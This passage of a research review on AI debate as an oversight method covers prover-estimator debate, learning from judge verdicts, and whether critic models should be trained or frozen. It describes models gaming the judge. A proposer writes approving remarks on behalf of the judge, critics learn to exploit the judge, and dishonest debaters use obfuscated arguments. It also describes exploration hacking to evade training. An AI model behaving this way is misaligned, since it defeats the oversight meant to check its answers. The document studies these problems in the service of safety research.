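*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced the form of debate that Guan and Hou later tried to train. This form of debate responds to the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into claims so hard that nobody can find the false one. For example, a debater might argue that a large number is prime by making ten claims, each that the number has no factors in a particular range. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so at least one claim must be false, but finding out which would mean factoring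 the number.

In their protocol, the estimator only has to give probabilities for the prover's claims. To earn a reward, the prover must pick a claim and correctly label its probability as too high or too low. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't identify which one is false, so it can't reliably earn a reward from the estimator's uncertainty.

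The main theorem concerns equilibria in which the prover leads and the estimator follows. At every such equilibrium, the prover answers correctly in nearly all cases, provided that it can answer all the smaller claims and that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in their probabilities. The researchers call the second condition stability, and they revised it in July 2026 after finding an error in the original theorem.

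The judging rule still comes first in this order, because humans judge the final claim under rules fixed in advance. The prover commits second, and the estimator, which is the prover's opponent and not the judge, replies to it. The order therefore only appears to conflict with the result of Anil and colleagues, who found that letting the prover lead works very badly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it. Guan and Hou updated their estimator five times as often as their prover, and neither learned much. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it proves only that a good estimator exists, using a construction that would need the true answers at every step and could not be run in practice. The computation the estimator needs also grows quickly with the number of claims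 at each step, by a formula that includes a factor of 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

In principle, the prover's average payoff shows whether training has worked, but the signal can be very small. The target payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the debate and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors in the smaller claims can affect the conclusion. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the target is 1/256, or about 0.004, while the payoff from the last round alone can range from −1 to 1. Detecting a 10% error rate would require measuring a difference of about 0.0004.

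*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on such training. Training must have settled, and it must have settled close to the equilibrium that the theory describes. Falling returns from further training are evidence that it has settled, but the paper offers only weak evidence, from much simpler games, that it settles near the equilibrium. The main danger it identifies is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. It describes the lack of a reliable way to rule this out as a major gap.

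### Learning from verdicts alone

Some work does analyse the learning process. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) studies players with low regret, meaning that over time they do almost as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When both players in a zero-sum game do this, their average play approaches an equilibrium. But the debaters can search for good replies under fixed payoffs, so they never have to learn how the judge decides.

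*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its debaters face a fixed judge whose rule they don't know. For each question, a proposer gives an answer, the two sides argue, and the judge returns a verdict. Nobody reveals the correct answer. The debaters may therefore fail to find a winning argument for the truth even when one exists.

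In one of their examples, the same question keeps coming up, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. One argument is decisive, and the judge gives the correct answer whenever the proposer uses it. With the other, the judge goes along with whatever the responder says. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument and keeps them until it loses. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the responder always agrees, the proposer then never loses and stays wrong forever. If the responder always objects, the proposer soon loses and tries something else, and on average it makes at most 1.5 mistakes in total.

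A responder that minimises its worst possible losses has no reason to object. In the worst case, the proposer always has the decisive argument and the responder loses whatever it does, so all its strategies are equally good by this standard. Lechner and colleagues suggest minimising regret instead, which counts only the losses the responder could have avoided. They prove that the number of wrong answers can't exceed the two debaters' combined regret.

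In another constructed case, even debaters that minimise regret can be wrong on half the questions, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments based on what they will learn from the verdict, even if one side loses. The researchers recommend exploring cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and the original reason for making debaters compete was that nobody knew how to reward that goal directly.

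Their results on judge errors apply even to debaters that cooperate. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, an occasional wrong label causes roughly one extra mistake. In debate, a wrong verdict can cause more than one. In one example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a perfect judge, but at least 150 on average if the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts, however long training continues. On harder problems, the number of extra mistakes per wrong verdict can be larger, growing in proportion to the number of mistakes the debaters would make with a perfect judge.

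These are worst cases, and real judges' errors may do less harm. But the worst cases are a reason to improve a judge's accuracy before debaters start learning from it. The theory also assumes that the judge's rule stays the same apart from these errors. Neither this work nor prover-estimator debate offers a guarantee for a judge that keeps learning alongside the debaters.

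## Whether the opposing debater must be trained too

Even when the judge is frozen, researchers must decide whether the proposer's opponent, the critic, should keep learning or have fixed weights. The evidence conflicts. In an experiment that imitated training by selecting the best of many samples, strengthening the critic had no detectable effect on the proposer's accuracy. But in preliminary training runs at Google DeepMind, a frozen critic was no better than no critic.

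### The case for each opponent

If the judge and the critic are both frozen, a given solution has the same expected reward throughout training, so the proposer has a stable target. Kenton and colleagues report that training the critic along with the proposer took more steps to reach peak accuracy and made the software more complicated. They add that two roles sharing one set of weights may interfere with each other's learning. The trained critics in their experiment also learned to exploit the judge, which a frozen critic can't learn to do.

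*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a compromise from outside debate. A second model scores how realistic a music model's output is, and this score is part of the music model's reward. Updating the scoring model at every step made training unstable, so the researchers update it only when its average reward to the music model over the last three updates is above a threshold, which means the music model has caught up. A critic could follow the same rule and pause training whenever it wins too often.

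The argument for training the critic is that the proposer can learn which errors a frozen critic misses, and the judge then hears no objection to them. In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues write that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. A frozen critic can try hard, but its skills don't improve, so it may fall behind as the proposer gets better.

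### A tree of solutions and critiques

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment studied the question in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) without updating any weights. For each problem, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge read each debate and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The proposer's score was the judge's probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no".

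This produces a tree of possible debates, and the researchers imitate training by choosing the branches that score best for each player. Best-of-$n$ means drawing $n$ items at random from a pool, with repeats allowed, and keeping the best. If the pool has $N$ items ranked from worst (1) to best ($N$), the chance of ending up with the item ranked $k$ is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

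The first term is the chance that nothing drawn ranks above $k$, and the second is the chance that everything drawn ranks below $k$. The formula lets the researchers vary the amount of selection without sampling again.

They apply the rule from the inside out. The critic selects the critiques that lower the proposer's score, which gives each solution an expected score against that critic. The proposer then selects among solutions by these expected scores. Here is an invented example with one correct solution, one wrong solution and two critiques of each:

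| | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Average (critic not optimised) | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A best-of-2 critic picks the more damaging of two critiques three times in four. That is enough to give the correct solution the higher score, because one of the critiques seriously damages the wrong solution. A best-of-2 proposer picks the higher-scoring solution three times in four, so its accuracy is 25% against the unoptimised critic and 75% against the optimised one.

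### Adding a critic helped, but optimising it did not

Arcadia Alignment used 28 problems, which were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F that the proposer had to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs software can check. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its hidden reasoning switched off. The researchers chose problems it solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. The researchers repeated the tests with two other debaters and two other judges.

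With no critic, stronger selection raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, it raised the proposer's score but lowered its accuracy, so judge hacking appeared even without training. A critic counteracted the hacking on the programming and Lean problems. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer further improved accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the judge more favourable.

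Replacing the ordinary critic with a best-of-10 critic barely changed the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks. Optimising the rebuttal also added little. The results were similar on 30 randomly chosen problems that Sonnet solved only some of the time.

The effect of optimising the critic varied between problems, which the averages don't show. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the stronger critiques more often gave a specific input on which the solution failed. On another problem, it lowered accuracy, and even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample.

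One of the published successes is less reassuring than it looks. The problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. Both critiques tested the formula on a centre point with two neighbours, where it gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, and the proposer scored 0.59. The stronger critique calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the proposer's score fell to zero.

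The correct value is 5. The walk takes one step to reach a neighbour, then four more on average to reach the other neighbour. The formula is wrong for this input, but the arithmetic that convinced the judge was also wrong. A similar miscalculation in a critique of a correct solution might have been just as convincing. Selecting the most damaging critiques favours true objections only to the extent that the judge can tell them from false ones.

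### Why the method could miss a small benefit

Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that training a critic is useless. The researchers give three reasons why their method could miss a small benefit:

- With little selection on the proposer's side, there is little for a better critic to improve. In the invented example, a proposer that draws only one solution is right half the time whatever the critic does.
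- With little selection on the critic's side, the ranking of solutions hardly changes.
- With a lot of selection, the result depends on a few extreme critiques from a limited pool, so the estimates become noisy.

For programming debates with a rebuttal, optimising the critic seemed to help slightly when the proposer was also strongly optimised. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the problems, solutions and critiques, and the range was too wide to show whether the benefit was real. More samples would reduce the noise, but the longer debates already took about 52,500 calls to the debater model for each problem, costing roughly $500.

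A follow-up comment on the Arcadia post distinguishes two uses of extra critiques. They can be averaged, which makes a solution's score less dependent on any single critique, or searched for the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while searching had little effect except in programming debates with both a critique and a rebuttal. In the main results, the "unoptimised" critic's scores were already averaged over 50 critiques, which makes it a much better opponent than a frozen critic that critiques each solution once.

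### Frozen critics in training runs

Kenton and colleagues, whose training runs updated the weights, reached the opposite conclusion. In preliminary experiments, they replaced the critic being trained with frozen models accessed through an API. The results were similar to or worse than those of the single-player baseline, in which the judge sees no critique. They take this as evidence that the critic must be trained alongside the proposer.

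That is a strong conclusion from a result they report in one sentence, without figures. Training may not have been the only difference between the frozen critic and the trained one. Their default prompt told critics to confirm correct solutions, and in the main runs critics learned from the reward to ignore this instruction. A frozen critic given the same prompt would have kept following it and endorsed any wrong solution it mistook for correct. The Arcadia prompts instead forbade the critic to concede.

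*RLAC* (2025) reports a fuller comparison, though without an AI judge. A generator writes a short biography or a program. A critic names one claim in the biography that is probably false, or one test the program will probably fail, and an outside checker determines whether the critic is right. The critic earns 1 if it has found a real error, and otherwise the generator earns 1, so the critic can't win by making up an error unless the checker is wrong.

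On the programming task, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. Its tests became small variations on earlier ones, and the generator learned to avoid them. A critic that trained alongside the generator stayed above 39%. The final programs differed much less. The generator solved 93.3% of HumanEval's 164 problems with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

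The biographies show more clearly what a generator learns from a frozen critic:

| Eight-sentence biographies | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Learning critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The share of correct facts is slightly higher with the frozen critic, but only because the generator learned to state fewer facts. With the learning critic, the generator stated more correct facts than before training and still removed most of the wrong ones. By then, about 81% of the claims the frozen critic challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the learning critic after 16 rounds.

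These results support training both players when the verdicts are reliable. When the researchers replaced the checker's findings with random ones, the biographies were slightly less accurate after training than before. A debate judge is less reliable than the checker but more reliable than random findings. The easier the judge is to fool, the more a critic in training gains from fooling it instead of finding errors.

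### Testing debaters against older opponents

A steady win rate doesn't show whether the critic has stopped learning, because both players may be improving at the same pace. Cross-play can show this by matching saved versions of each player from different stages. These invented figures show the proposer's win rate when both have improved:

| | Early critic | Late critic |
|---|---|---|
| Early proposer | 60% | 45% |
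| Late proposer | 75% | 60% |

Kenton and colleagues ran this test on a debate training run that limited critiques to 100 words. They matched each proposer with critics from the same point in training and from points 5% of the run earlier and later. Later proposers won more often against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics won more often against a given proposer only during roughly the first 25%. After that, neither player improved consistently, and the two showed no clear sign of cycling through strategies.

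The proposer's accuracy on unseen problems also levelled off at about 40%, so the plateau seems to mean that learning had stopped, rather than that both players were still improving. But the test can't show that the early gains were in mathematics. The judge decides who wins, so a critic that became better at misleading the judge would get the same results as one that became better at finding errors. The test also compares only neighbouring checkpoints, so it could miss a slow cycle.

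The timing also suggests that a critic could train for the first quarter of a run and then be frozen. Between about 25% and 40% of the run, the proposer kept improving although its critic apparently did not. This evidence is indirect, because both roles shared weights and the critic may have kept changing its tactics without winning more.

### What the critic knows and what the judge accepts

Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train the critic on a frozen proposer's solutions. The critic learned to classify the solutions as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict.

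This suggests the harder part is getting the judge to agree. The rules may have made this harder, because the judge ruled only on the final answer. A critic that found a bad step hadn't yet shown that the answer was wrong, and someone still had to work out the correct one.

The comparison doesn't isolate persuasion, because the critic trained to convince the judge also had to learn to classify solutions, and from a less direct reward. Starting its training from the critic that had already learned to classify would show how much of the difficulty came from convincing the judge.

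*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tests how readily judges change their minds. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Neither debater had any debate training. Judges picked a statement before and after reading the debate.

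The human part had 507 participants in five conditions. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy by about 16 points, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single consultant. The debate group started below chance, at 41.3%, so part of its gain could have come from people abandoning a false belief and guessing. The debate group's final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, which is a more cautious estimate of the benefit.

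The researchers gave AI judges a mistaken starting belief through the system prompt, and most judges still held it after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, and GPT-5.2 went from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges may only have been following their instructions, so they are an imperfect match for people who really believe something false. But some small models also did badly without an implanted belief. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates.

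Claude Sonnet 4's beliefs changed more readily in consultancy than in debate. When its initial belief was false, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21%, and when it was true, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75%. A likely reason is that a debate always includes a debater defending the judge's existing belief. This protects a judge that is right, but it also makes it harder for a critic to correct a judge that has wrongly accepted a solution.

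Letting AI judges discuss a debate improved their accuracy only in panels that mixed models, and using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In seven-judge panels of mixed models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A mixed panel might therefore respond better to a critic's valid objections, though each verdict would cost more.

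If a judge rarely changes its mind for good reasons, a better critic can't help the proposer much. That could help explain both the Arcadia result and the slow progress of the critic trained to convince. It doesn't explain why frozen critics failed at DeepMind while learning ones succeeded with the same judge.

### Why the results may conflict

The most plausible explanation is that the Arcadia proposer never became more skilled. Selection picks its better solutions but doesn't change the model that writes them, so a frozen critic can't fall behind. In the DeepMind runs, the proposer started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it, so a critic that was good enough at the start may have been too weak later.

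The untrained critic may also have been too weak from the start. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They recommend checking for this advantage before using debate to supply rewards on a new kind of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably had this advantage over the Arcadia judges. The DeepMind critic had to learn much of its skill at classifying solutions, which a frozen critic could not do.

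Selection is also much weaker than training at spreading a rare trick. Best-of-20 can make a kind of solution at most 20 times more likely, so a trick that appears in one solution in 10,000 would still appear in no more than one in 500. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick appear on nearly every problem, as happened when the unopposed DeepMind proposer wrote approving remarks on behalf of the judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method works on each problem separately and can't detect tricks that carry over from one to the next. A learning critic would be most useful against these tricks, because once it has learned to counter one, it can do so wherever the trick appears.

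Averaging may also explain some of the difference. Arcadia used 50 critiques per solution, while the DeepMind training system used one, which gives a noisier reward. Over many updates the noise should mostly cancel out, so it would explain slow learning better than a lower peak.

The difficulty of the problems probably matters. A better critic should help most where it can find the error but an ordinary critic usually misses it. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its problems may have been too easy, because an ordinary critic and a rebuttal had already brought accuracy close to its limit on two of the three tasks. But on the problem where optimising the critic did harm, finding a counterexample was too hard even for the strongest critic.

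### An experiment that could settle it

The Arcadia researchers planned to compare their method with full training runs, but they don't appear to have published the comparison by early December 2026. A useful version would train the same proposer against the same frozen judge under five conditions:

| Critic | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| None | The baseline |
| Frozen from the start, one critique per solution | Whether an untrained critic is enough |
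| Frozen from the start, averaged over several critiques | Whether noise is the problem |
| Trained for the first quarter of the run, then frozen | Whether the critic needs skill or continued learning |
| Trained throughout | Whether continued learning adds anything |

Every critic would need to start from the same model, with its own weights and a prompt that forbids conceding. The proposer would need the same learning rate and the same number of updates in each condition. If the critic frozen after a quarter of the run did as well as the one trained throughout, the benefit would come from the critic's skill, and researchers could skip most of its training. If only the critic trained throughout worked, it would have to be adapting to new tricks that the proposer kept learning. Repeating the experiment on easier and harder problems would test the effect of difficulty.

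Without any new training, researchers could take solutions from late in an existing run and have both the original critic and the latest one critique them, with the same judge and several critiques per solution. If the judge separated right from wrong solutions equally well with either critic, training the critic would have done little to improve the verdicts on those solutions. The original critic might still have been a poor training opponent, because a proposer trained against it would have learned to exploit its particular weaknesses.
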